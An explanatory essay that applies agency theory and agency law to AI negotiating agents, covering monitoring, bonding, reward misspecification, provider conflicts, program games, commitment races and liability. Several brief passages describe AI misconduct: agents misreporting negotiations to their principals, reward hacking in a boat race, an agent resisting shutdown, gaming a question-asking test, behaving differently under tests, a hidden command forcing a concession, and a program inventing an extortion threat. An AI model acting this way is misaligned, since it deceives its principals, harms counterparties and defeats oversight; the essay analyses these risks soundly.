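Monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss all still arise when the negotiator is a program, but each takes a different form. Some of the AI agents that Pan and colleagues tested misreported the talks to their own principals. A client with a dishonest estate agent could withhold the commission, sue, or warn other clients. These penalties would have no effect on a program, but the principal may be able to read every message it sent.

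### Complete records and limited time

Human agents do much of their work in meetings and phone calls that the principal can't observe. But a developer can design a program to record everything it does. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can also see the intermediate reasoning an AI agent writes out while it plans.

Someone still has to read the records. Suppose a company's agent negotiates 10,000 small contracts a year. At five minutes per transcript, reading them all would take more than 800 hours. If 1% of the deals contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 63% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls below 10%.

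The reader also has to recognise a mistake. People often delegate because they lack the time or skill to do the work, so they have trouble judging it. A second program could check the first, but Kolt warns that it may have the same weaknesses, and that people may trust the pair more than they should. The written reasoning is also an imperfect guide, because researchers still don't know how to establish what information a model contains or whether its output reflects that information accurately.

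Easy monitoring can even hurt a principal. Gerratana and Koçkesen argue that a buyer's threat to refuse a high price is credible because he doesn't know what offers his agent has received. A program that forwards every offer to him removes that ignorance.

### An agent with nothing to forfeit

Human agents can guarantee good conduct by risking something they value, such as a deposit or a reputation, but a program has no savings or career to lose. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Offering a program 10% of the price therefore won't change its behavior unless its training happens to make it respond to such offers.

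Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that building an agent that cares about its own money would create the very conflict of interest that agency law is meant to solve. Similarly, an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down, depriving the principal of an important remedy.

The provider, which does have money and a reputation, can offer a guarantee instead. Suppose it promises to refund any loss when its agent signs a deal outside the principal's limits. If that happens in 1% of deals and costs 500 each time, the provider pays an average of 5 per deal. A provider whose agent makes the mistake a tenth as often would pay only 0.5 per deal for the same promise. A generous guarantee therefore compensates the principal for the agent's mistakes and is also some evidence that the agent rarely makes them.

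Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a program's willingness to ask for human input might also signal that its aims match its principal's. An agent loses less by being corrected when it shares its principal's aims. But counting the questions wouldn't be enough, because a program that understood the test could ask only about matters on which it expected to agree with the principal.

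### Mistakes without bad intentions

The usual worry about human agents is motivation, as when an executive puts personal gain ahead of shareholders' interests. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence. A customer service agent that misstates its company's policy in an unfamiliar situation isn't trying to gain anything, so a bonus for accuracy wouldn't help.

Residual loss also comes from incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an employment contract with a reward function, the formula that scores a program's behavior during training. Both are incomplete for much the same reasons: nobody can foresee every situation, extra detail takes time and money, and some goals are too hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score well by circling a group of targets and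 never finished the race.

People handle gaps in their contracts better than programs do. Suppose a mover's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job if she breaks it. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

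A negotiator's instructions also rely on unwritten terms, such as not promising a delivery date that the factory can't meet. Current language models have learned far more about human customs than the robot in this example, but they may fail to identify which customs matter to a particular principal. Imas and colleagues' specification hazard is a problem of this kind.

Training an agent harder on what is easy to measure can make the overall result worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, a provider that trains its negotiator only on price may produce one that saves 2% on a contract but loses the supplier.

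Economists sometimes solve the agency problem by selling the business to the agent. Cai and Cont's franchise-style contract for the most able agent comes close to this. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent for a program is to give it all of the principal's aims, including goodwill and future business. But the problem arises because the principal can't write all of those aims down.

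### The provider as a second principal

An AI agent's behaviour depends partly on decisions the provider made before the principal wrote any instructions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this stacked delegation, because an organisation delegates its judgment to a system whose limits another company has set. The organisation can change its prompts but not the system's training.

Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow the developer's standards. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. By Park's measure, reversing a recommendation that a model makes 99% of the time takes a shift about three times as large as reversing one it makes 90% of the time.

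These tests involved business decisions rather than negotiations, but they suggest that a principal may be unable to get a tougher negotiator just by rewriting the agent's instructions. This can be good, since some of the same limits may stop an agent from lying to an opponent.

A provider may also have a financial reason to favor someone other than the user. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that companies may steer agents to put their own interests ahead of users' interests. No rule requires the companies to disclose such conflicts. The brief proposes a legal duty of loyalty for those that develop or deploy consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

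Suppose one shop sells a laptop for 1,000 and another sells it for 1,030 but pays the provider a referral fee of 40. An agent that chooses the second shop costs its user 30 and earns the provider 40. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. In the polemical essay *Agents vs ecommerce*, Doctorow (2026) goes further and claims that Google plans to make AI profitable by helping merchants charge shoppers more.

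Competition could help advertisers get agents that serve their interests. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, note that advertising platforms often supply the agents that bid for advertisers in the platforms' own auctions. If such an agent served the auctioneer instead, they expect another company would offer advertisers a better one. But advertisers would have to notice the difference, and the participants in *Project Deal* didn't seem to notice when they had a weaker agent.

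Kolt also considers a negotiation in which the same company runs both the buyer's and the seller's agents. Under common law, a human agent's duty of loyalty forbids the agent to help the other side in the principal's transaction. One remedy is to get every principal's informed consent, but that is hardly practical for a service with millions of users.

The danger depends on how the provider earns its money. If it charges a flat fee for each completed deal, it earns the same whatever the price, so it may prefer agents that concede easily. If it takes a percentage of the price, its interests are closer to the seller's.

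Complete loyalty to the user isn't obviously the right goal either. Kolt argues that an agent devoted to one person's interests may harm everyone else. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it lets its own agents haggle for users. If the report is right, the company is looking for limits that principals would sometimes rather not have. For example, a seller who could gain 30 from a false claim loses that gain if her agent refuses to make it.

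### Four ways to fail

A bad result doesn't show whether an agent had the wrong goal, pursued the right goal badly, or did its own job well but failed to work with the other side's agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these possibilities. The table applies the paper's categories to a sale.

| | Alignment: do they want the same things? | Capabilities: can they get what they want? |
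|---|---|---|
| An agent and its principal | The agent wants a quick sale and the seller wants a high price | The agent wants a high price but misjudges what the buyer would pay |
| The two agents | Each agent wants a price that the other can't accept | A deal would suit both agents, but they don't find it |

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars. Each car gets a payoff of 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, though they would have averaged 4 by splitting up. This happens even if each car's payoffs exactly match its passenger's preferences. If one passenger would have preferred the view from the beach road, that car has also failed its own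 principal.

Each kind of failure has a measure that runs from 0 to 1. An agent's individual capability is the share of the available gain that it achieves, given what the others do. If an agent's best possible reply would earn 100 and its worst 20, it scores 0.8 by earning 84. In the car example, collective capability is 0 if the cars average 3, as they do by acting separately, and 1 if they reach the best possible average of 4. An average of 3.5 would score 0.5.

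Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. The limit has one part for differences between agents and their principals, one for individual mistakes, one for failures to cooperate, and a remainder that depends partly on whether the agents weigh the two sides' gains as the principals do. Perfect scores on the first three guarantee that no other outcome would make one principal better off without hurting another, but they don't guarantee the highest average.

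These measures are harder to use in practice. The researchers could estimate alignment fairly easily from simulated data, but their data included the agents' own payoffs, which a real principal can't see. Capabilities were harder to estimate, because estimating them requires knowing how well the agents could have done.

Bargaining poses another difficulty, because a seller may benefit from sending an agent whose preferences differ from hers. If she chooses one with a target of 90, it is misaligned by this measure, but she may earn far more with it than with a perfect copy of herself. Sourbut and colleagues mention strategic delegation but leave aside how principals respond to each other's choice of agents.

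### When a flawed agent is worth using

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate to an agent with different beliefs and values. They weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what opportunities it can reach.

One of their examples can be put in terms of a deal that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to the principal. She would accept it, because it is worth 2 on average. Her agent knows more, because it can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If it shared her values, it would accept only when the remaining two values had a positive average, and she would get about 2.33 on average.

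But suppose the agent values accepting a deal either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. It then accepts some bad deals and refuses some good ones, and her average falls to about 1.92. She would do better deciding for herself, although a slightly more loyal agent with the same information would be worth using.

Whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on which options the agent can reach. In another example, the principal has access to three gambles and would average about 0.67 by taking only those worth taking. An agent with the same beliefs and values has access to five, including two good ones that she can't reach, and would average 1.9. She would therefore gain by using the agent even if it charged a fee of 1. For the same reason, an AI agent that can contact hundreds of suppliers may be worth using even if it bargains a little worse with each one than its principal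 would.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision must trust the agent's judgment completely and share its values almost exactly. The requirements are much weaker for particular kinds of decision, so a company could sensibly let a program buy its stationery but not negotiate a merger. However, their model has no opponent who responds to the choice of agent, so it can't show when a tougher or more trusting agent would change the offers the principal receives.

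### One mistake in a hundred deals

A company that needs 100 human negotiators has to hire 100 different people. With AI, it can run 100 copies of one program. Suppose that in each deal the negotiator's error moves the price above or below the right level, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is

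10 × √100 = 100

If every copy makes the same error, nothing cancels out, and it is

10 × 100 = 1,000

This matters even when the errors are only weakly correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 330, more than three times the figure for independent negotiators.

This calculation is about risk rather than average performance. A program that costs its principal 2 on every deal costs 200 over 100 deals, and so would 100 people who each handled one deal and lost the same amount on average. But an opponent who discovers a weakness in the program, such as an opening line that makes it concede, can use it in every deal until someone notices, whereas a weakness discovered in one person can be used only against that person.

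Copying has advantages too. A company that tests one copy thoroughly learns about all of them, and the provider can correct all of them at once. Testing 100 human negotiators would cost far more, and the company would have to test a replacement whenever one of them left.

A company might try to spread the risk by using models from several providers. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, had 25 models from five providers bid in a simulated auction, and 17 of them, including at least one from each provider, made the same bids as one another in all 25 cases. They had all found essentially the best strategy, so their identical bids don't prove that they have a common fault. Still, using models from different providers doesn't guarantee different behavior.

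### Principals who misinform their own agents

The principal can also mislead the agent, and sometimes benefits from it. Kolumbus and Nisan studied users who each tell a program what they want and have it play the same game many times for them. The programs learn from the results until they do about as well as if they had repeated the best single action throughout.

One of their examples, with the numbers scaled up here, is a market with two firms. The price is 60 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each agent learns to make 10 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns 100. If one firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 22.5, that agent makes 15 units, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 7.5. The price falls to 37.5, but the first firm earns 112.5 because it sells more.

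The rival can do the same. In equilibrium, both firms report a cost of 24, each agent makes 12 units, and each firm earns 72. Both firms end up worse off, as with the sales bonuses in Fershtman and Judd's model.

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, however, misreporting leaves both users better off than honesty. In a third, each user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but when both misreport, their payoffs are the same as if both had been honest.

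The firm's lie works even though the rival never sees it, because the programs meet repeatedly and the rival's agent learns to expect high output without knowing the reason for it. This seems to contradict Katz's argument that a secret contract can't influence an opponent, but in a single negotiation the opponent would have no such chance to learn.

According to Dube, a principal should tell her agent the truth if and only if it would then choose the best action she could get it to take with any report. The learning agent in the duopoly doesn't meet this condition, because although it responds well to the rival's current output, a more aggressive agent would have made the rival produce less.

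Limits on what an agent may do can also reward clients for lying to it. In Dube's experiment, each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, against a rival bid equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. A client who values the item at 200 does best with a bid of 100. Most models correctly bid half of whatever value the client reported, but Dube then reduced each bid by 60% of any amount above 40. An honest client's bid fell to 64, for an expected gain of about 29. If the same client reported a value of 380, the model would bid 190, the limit would reduce that to 100, and the expected gain would be about 33.

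Exaggerating helped with all 25 models. Dube proves that honesty can't be the best policy whenever a limit gives an honest principal less than the best result but leaves that result available to someone who misreports. A stricter limit, which allowed no bid above 40, removed the reason to lie but reduced clients' expected gain by an average of 16.2.

A gentler solution is to let the agent choose the best permitted action, instead of altering its choice afterwards. When Dube gave five models a short list of permitted bids that included the best one, four chose it, so their clients had no reason to exaggerate. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, bid too much. The auctions had an artificial limit, so they don't show how often real providers' safeguards reward dishonest instructions.

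A seller who would accept 50 might tell her agent that she can't take less than 80. This commits her in much the same way as a target contract, with the same risk of losing a sale, but she doesn't have to pay an agent to be stubborn. If the agent also exaggerates her demands, as some of those tested by Pan and colleagues did, it may reject deals that even her false instructions would have allowed.

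### Does agency theory fit a program at all?

Agency theory usually assumes that agents have their own interests, respond to pay and agree to take the job. The table compares how well these assumptions fit an AI agent and the company behind it.

| Assumption | AI agent | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Has interests of its own | Not necessarily, but its training may give it aims that differ from the principal's | Yes |
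| Responds to pay | Not by default | Yes |
| Agrees to act for the principal | Not in the usual legal sense | Yes, through its terms of service |

The first assumption is the least clear-cut. Kolt wrote in 2025 that there was limited but growing evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a program can conflict with its principal without having selfish desires. If its training rewards something other than what she wants, it will pursue that instead, even at her expense.

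Results that depend on pay don't apply to the program itself. For example, it doesn't need extra pay to reveal its ability, as Cai and Cont's human agents do. But the principal still can't observe everything or write complete instructions, so she faces residual loss.

Much of the theory of strategic delegation also applies to programs, because it depends on what the agent prefers, not why. For example, a principal could replace Kirstein's failure payment with an instruction to treat a failed negotiation as worth 5, provided that the program follows the instruction and the opponent believes it will.

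The lack of consent matters more to lawyers than to economists. Ross's broad definition of agency doesn't require consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law that Kolt relies on, does require it, and recognises only people and organisations as agents. Some scholars want to change the law to accommodate programs. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this work, observes that the scholarship relies heavily on common law and neglects other traditions, such as civil and religious law. Arguments based on an agent's duty of loyalty may therefore be less useful in countries with different rules.

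The provider fits all three assumptions, so a principal can still influence the agent indirectly through how she pays the provider. For example, she could pay it a share of whatever its agent saves her. But if the provider paid for the computing and received only a small share of the savings, it would have a reason to stop too early, like the estate agent on a 3% commission.

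## What makes a program's promise or threat binding?

A seller can tell her program never to accept less than 80. As with a human agent, this helps her only if the buyer believes that the program will follow the instruction and that nobody will change it. The buyer may be able to read the program's code, which might convince him in a way a person can't. The law can also hold the seller to what her program agrees to, even if nobody reads the code.

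### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses on the player's behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. McAfee and Howard described such programs in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz developed the idea into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The theory relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

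In Gilson and Mnookin's prisoner's dilemma, two clients get 50 each if both disclose their information and 35 each if both hide it, but one who hides while the other discloses gets 70 and leaves the other with 15. Suppose both submit Tennenholtz's program, which in this case has one rule:

If the other program is identical to this one, disclose. Otherwise, hide.

The two programs match, so both disclose and each client gets 50. A client who submits anything else will face a program that hides, and will get at most 35. Neither client can gain by changing programs, so this is a program equilibrium. The clients cooperate even though they meet only once, and the threat to hide is credible because the program runs without needing anyone's approval.

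Tennenholtz proved a similar result for games with any number of players. Each program contains a plan for what everyone should do and a punishment for any player who submits a different program. These programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as they would if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

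The weakness of these programs is that they must be identical to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other is in Python. Even an extra blank line would have the same effect. Two companies that both wanted to cooperate but wrote their programs separately would each get 35.

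### Judging a program by what it does

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that ignores how the opponent's code is written. With a small probability, say 5%, it discloses. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to find out what that program would do against it, and does the same.

If both clients submit this program, the first client's program simulates the second's, which simulates the first's, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain by disclosing. Every earlier run then copies that choice, so both clients disclose. The chain takes 19 simulations on average.

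A client who submits a program that always hides will catch the opponent disclosing 5% of the time. The average gain is

0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 35 = 36.75

That is still well below 50. Cutting the probability to 1% would leave less to exploit, but the chain would average 99 simulations. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

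Another approach is for a program to cooperate only after proving mathematically that its opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program of this kind can cooperate with one that uses simulation, so companies don't all have to choose the same design.

Simulation is harder with three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, so the process might never end. It can also be unclear whom to punish, because one player may be defecting only in response to another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which they use to decide when to stop simulating and to reconstruct who defected first.

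### Too many possible agreements

Commitments that depend on each other can be contradictory. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, rather than to the action that results from it. In the example, each shop's advertisement would have to name a price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

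In another of their examples, which resembles Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyers, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer who cooperates only with lawyers of the same kind. Hiring one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, they avoid a costly fight.

Economists call a result a "folk theorem" if it shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Kalai and colleagues proved one for commitments. For any two-player game with a finite number of choices, they constructed a set of voluntary commitments that can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff that the other can't stop them from getting. They caution that these commitments are mathematical constructions and may not be natural in real life.

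This helps people in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help a seller and a buyer agree on a price. As with matching target contracts, almost any price can be an equilibrium. The seller and buyer now have to agree on a program instead of a price. If the seller's program trades only at 80 and the buyer's trades only at 20, there is no deal.

Conditional commitments can still help when players have private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players who can make revealing their information conditional on the other side's commitment. For example, a buyer who values a good at 100 would normally hide this, because the seller would raise her price if she knew. His program could reveal the figure only to a program that will split the gain equally.

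### The race to commit first

Even programs that can read each other may end up with incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

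Each person expects the other to submit a program that tries for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that will choose the other slot no matter what. The best reply is a program that always chooses one's own favourite. Both people submit one, so they never meet. With these payoffs, the gamble is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other person's program is more than one-third likely to give way and would otherwise also insist on its owner's favourite. The programs can read each other perfectly, but neither can change its choice in response.

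Two people whose binding letters cross in the post can end up committed to incompatible demands, and programs could make this problem worse. If one side learns that the other has already committed to a tough demand, it usually does best to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it learns anything about the other, which is also when their demands are most likely to clash. A careful agent that studies its opponent first may lose to a reckless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, warns that credible commitments could lead several parties to lock in demands that can't all be met.

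A compulsory waiting period might help. Each side would announce its commitment, see the other's, and then decide whether to make its own final. A seller who had announced 80 and a buyer who had announced 20 could still back down. But each might wait for the other to do so, which would start a new race.

It is unclear whether more capable AI systems would avoid the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that they could do so by not simulating each other until they had committed. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw and now suggests only that the proposed solution could stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

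### Can today's AI agents make these commitments?

Reading an opponent's program is difficult even when the code is short. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysis of opponents' code was so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top programs ignored it. Language models have made such analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote Python programs for repeated games and developed ways to analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it.

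But an AI agent's behaviour comes mainly from its instructions and the model's weights, the enormous set of numbers produced by training, rather than from readable code. Principals usually keep the instructions private, as they do with human agents' contracts. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal what the agent will do, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

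Simulation is more promising because a buyer could run the seller's agent without understanding how it works. He would need the same model and the seller's exact instructions. If both sides used the same publicly available model, they could exchange instructions and test each other's agents.

Such tests give only partial evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. Suppose the seller's agent refuses a price of 50 in all 20 of the buyer's tests. An agent that gives in 14% of the time would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The tests would also be misleading if the agent could tell them from a real negotiation.

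The buyer also can't be sure that the agent he tested is the one he will face. The seller may show him one set of instructions and use another, or the provider may update the model overnight. The seller can also switch the agent off after the buyer refuses and sell to him for 50 herself. Program games rule all this out by assuming that the submitted program makes the final choice.

However, an opponent may not need to see everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), whose theorems are computer-checked, includes programs with only partial information about their opponents. These programs assign weights to several hypotheses and choose an action based on whether one side has enough weight.

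The ordinary software around the model may be easier to bind than the model itself. A company could use a payment system that rejects any purchase above 80, whatever its agent agrees to. DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. A seller could deposit 50 in one and forfeit it if she sells for less than 80. The buyer wouldn't have to trust the seller's agent, but the smart contract would need a reliable source for the sale price. Otherwise, the seller could sell for less and report 80.

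### Proving what an agent saw and which rule it ran

Attestation is technical proof of some fact about a program, such as what data it received or which code it ran. It could let a seller prove something about her agent without revealing everything about it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that sets a price for each buyer and a buyer's agent that decides whether to accept it.

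The seller tells her agent to leave the buyer a certain share of the product's value, and the buyer tells his agent to demand a certain share. If these shares are h and k, there is a deal only if

(1 − h) × seller's estimate of the value ≤ (1 − k) × buyer's estimate of the value

Suppose both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and the buyer's agent estimates it at 90, the seller's agent asks for 80 and the buyer's agent will pay at most 72. The talks fail even though both principals chose the same rule.

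Proof of what the seller's agent observed can sometimes solve this. In an example based on Xie's numbers, a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 300 to the buyer. Each agent has a separate clue to the value. The seller's agent's clue is right 78% of the time, the buyer's agent's clue is right 72% of the time, and both point to 300. The seller's agent estimates the value at 256 and asks 205, but the buyer's agent estimates it at 244 and will pay only 195. If the seller can prove what her agent's clue was, the buyer's agent can combine both clues. Its estimate then rises to 280 and its limit to 224, so it accepts the price of 205.

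If the buyer's clue had pointed to 100, the same proof would raise his agent's limit from 125 to 173, which is still below the asking price.

Proof of which rule the seller's agent ran is useful when the buyer suspects the agent of charging as much as it can, because he may refuse a price he could afford rather than deal with such a seller. This proof can also make it unnecessary to prove the clue. The seller's rule sets a price of 205 after a good clue and 115 after a bad one, so a buyer's agent that knows the rule can infer the clue from the price.

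Neither proof helps if the principals want incompatible shares. When their agents agree on what the product is worth, a seller who will leave the buyer only 10% of the value can't satisfy a buyer who demands 30%.

Xie also finds that proof can lead principals to choose less defensive rules. In one example, the product is worth 100 or 300. The seller can let her agent choose the most profitable price or limit it to a price that buyers with either clue would accept. The buyer can demand 5% or 25% of the value. Without proof, the seller lets her agent choose the price, and the buyer demands 25%. When she can prove which rule her agent ran, she limits the price, and the buyer demands only 5%. Her payoff rises from about 85 to 110, so she would pay up to about 24 for the proof.

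This example assumes that restraint earns the seller five times as much goodwill in later deals when she can prove it, and Xie has no data from real markets to test it. Sellers may also provide too little proof, because some of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer need to check prices. But a seller may spend too much on proving that her agent had a good clue if the proof only helps her charge more.

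A seller could use the same technology to make a threat by proving that her agent runs a rule that refuses any price below 80. The buyer would then know the rule, but he would also need to know that she can't replace it after he refuses to pay that much. Xie's model assumes that principals can't easily override their agents. Without that assumption, attestation makes an agent's contract visible but doesn't prevent renegotiation.

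### When does an agent's deal bind the principal?

Courts can make a promise binding even if the other side knows nothing about the agent's code. When the agent is human, American courts look at whether the agent had authority to make the deal.

Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services would have cost $100 or $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss stressed speed and didn't mention cost.

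Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably rely on what the principal has led them to believe. Suppose the seller tells the buyer that her agent can settle the price, but privately forbids the agent to accept less than 80. If the agent accepts 60 anyway, she is still bound. She could avoid this by telling the buyer about the limit, which she would also have to do to use it as a commitment.

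A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by approving it afterwards. If the agent had no authority of any kind to accept 60, the seller can reject the deal or ratify it. If she ratifies it, the deal binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. To ratify, she generally has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so she can't keep the buyer's money and drop the warranty her agent promised.

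Desai and Riedl explain why the law doesn't let principals disown their agents whenever they like. If it did, principals would keep the profitable deals and reject the others, and nobody could rely on an agent's word.

The law on contracts made by software is older than today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The official commentary treats these programs, despite their name, as tools of the people who use them.

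The United Nations commission on trade law takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024), which has legal force only where a country enacts it. It treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

Under an exception in an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a seller's program is meant to get about $20,000 for a car. If it agrees to $18,000, she would normally have to honour the deal. If the buyer used a hidden command to make it accept $200, he couldn't hold her to it. A price of $11,000 would be harder to judge, because it could result from a mistake or from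 the seller being in a hurry. A very generous promise from a program may therefore be less binding than a modest one.

The parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance how their programs can bind them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. For example, two companies could agree that no deal is binding until a manager at each company confirms it. This would protect both from their programs' mistakes, but it would also leave the final decision to the managers, so neither company could commit to a position by using a program that won't make concessions.

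### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI program is not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency requires consent, and a legal agent also needs assets of its own because it can be liable for losses. A program has no such assets, however independently it operates.

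DeMott thinks courts could still borrow from apparent authority. A company that presents a program to customers as able to make deals would then have to honour those deals, even if the program had departed from its instructions. Mik replies that this may be unnecessary, since people are already responsible for the tools they use. Apparent authority may also fit badly, because it depends on an outsider seeing an agent and a principal as separate. Someone using a shop's chatbot may think they are dealing with the shop itself, and when two programs negotiate, there may be nobody present to form a belief.

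A Canadian case supports Mik's point. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to give it to him. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

Calling programs agents could also hurt principals, because the law generally assumes that a principal knows any important facts her agent learns while working for her. If a house seller's program had processed a survey that mentioned a leaking roof, a court might treat her as knowing about the leak, even if she had never read the survey. Mik warns against applying this rule to AI, because it is hard to establish what a model "knows".

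Desai and Riedl agree that software can't be a legal agent, but they use agency law as a guide to what developers should build. In *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they compare actual authority with the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user meant. For example, an agent asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake shouldn't book a flight to Japan. They argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to two other concerns of agency law, loyalty to the principal and what outsiders need to know.

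For example, a human agent who hides that he represents someone else becomes personally liable for the deal. This gives him a reason to disclose it, but a program has nothing to lose. Desai and Riedl propose building the disclosure requirement into the software instead. A buyer's program could refuse to negotiate until the seller's program had identified its principal and the limits of its authority. This could be more reliable than the threat of a lawsuit, which a human agent may choose to risk.

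### Who answers for an unlawful threat?

Courts enforce many promises but don't help people carry out unlawful threats. If a seller gets a price of 80 by threatening to publish the buyer's medical records, the buyer can normally ask a court to undo the deal. If the seller told her program to make the threat, she is as responsible as if she had written the message herself. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

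The outcome is less clear if she only told the program to "get at least 80, whatever it takes", and it came up with the threat itself. The buyer would still have a strong case for undoing the deal, because she shouldn't profit from a threat made on her behalf. But he might also want compensation, and prosecutors might want to charge someone with extortion.

A claim for compensation could depend on how much control the seller had, what she authorised and whether she could have foreseen the threat. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that these questions from tort law also matter for AI agents. They are hardest to answer when the user didn't choose the harm and the developer didn't foresee it.

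Extortion usually requires intent. If a seller's program makes a threat, the seller may not have intended it, and a court can't imprison the program. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes that the law could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without treating the system as a person. People would remain responsible for that conduct.

If a human employee had made the threat, the buyer could usually sue both the employee and the employer. With a program, he may have to choose between suing its user and suing its provider. The provider might be liable for a defective product, but its terms of service may try to shift the risk to the user. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes responsibility for AI agents in the United States as unsettled and expects courts to draw on agency law, product liability and contracts. *AI Agents'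 Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with an AI agent's hidden principals but could be adapted.

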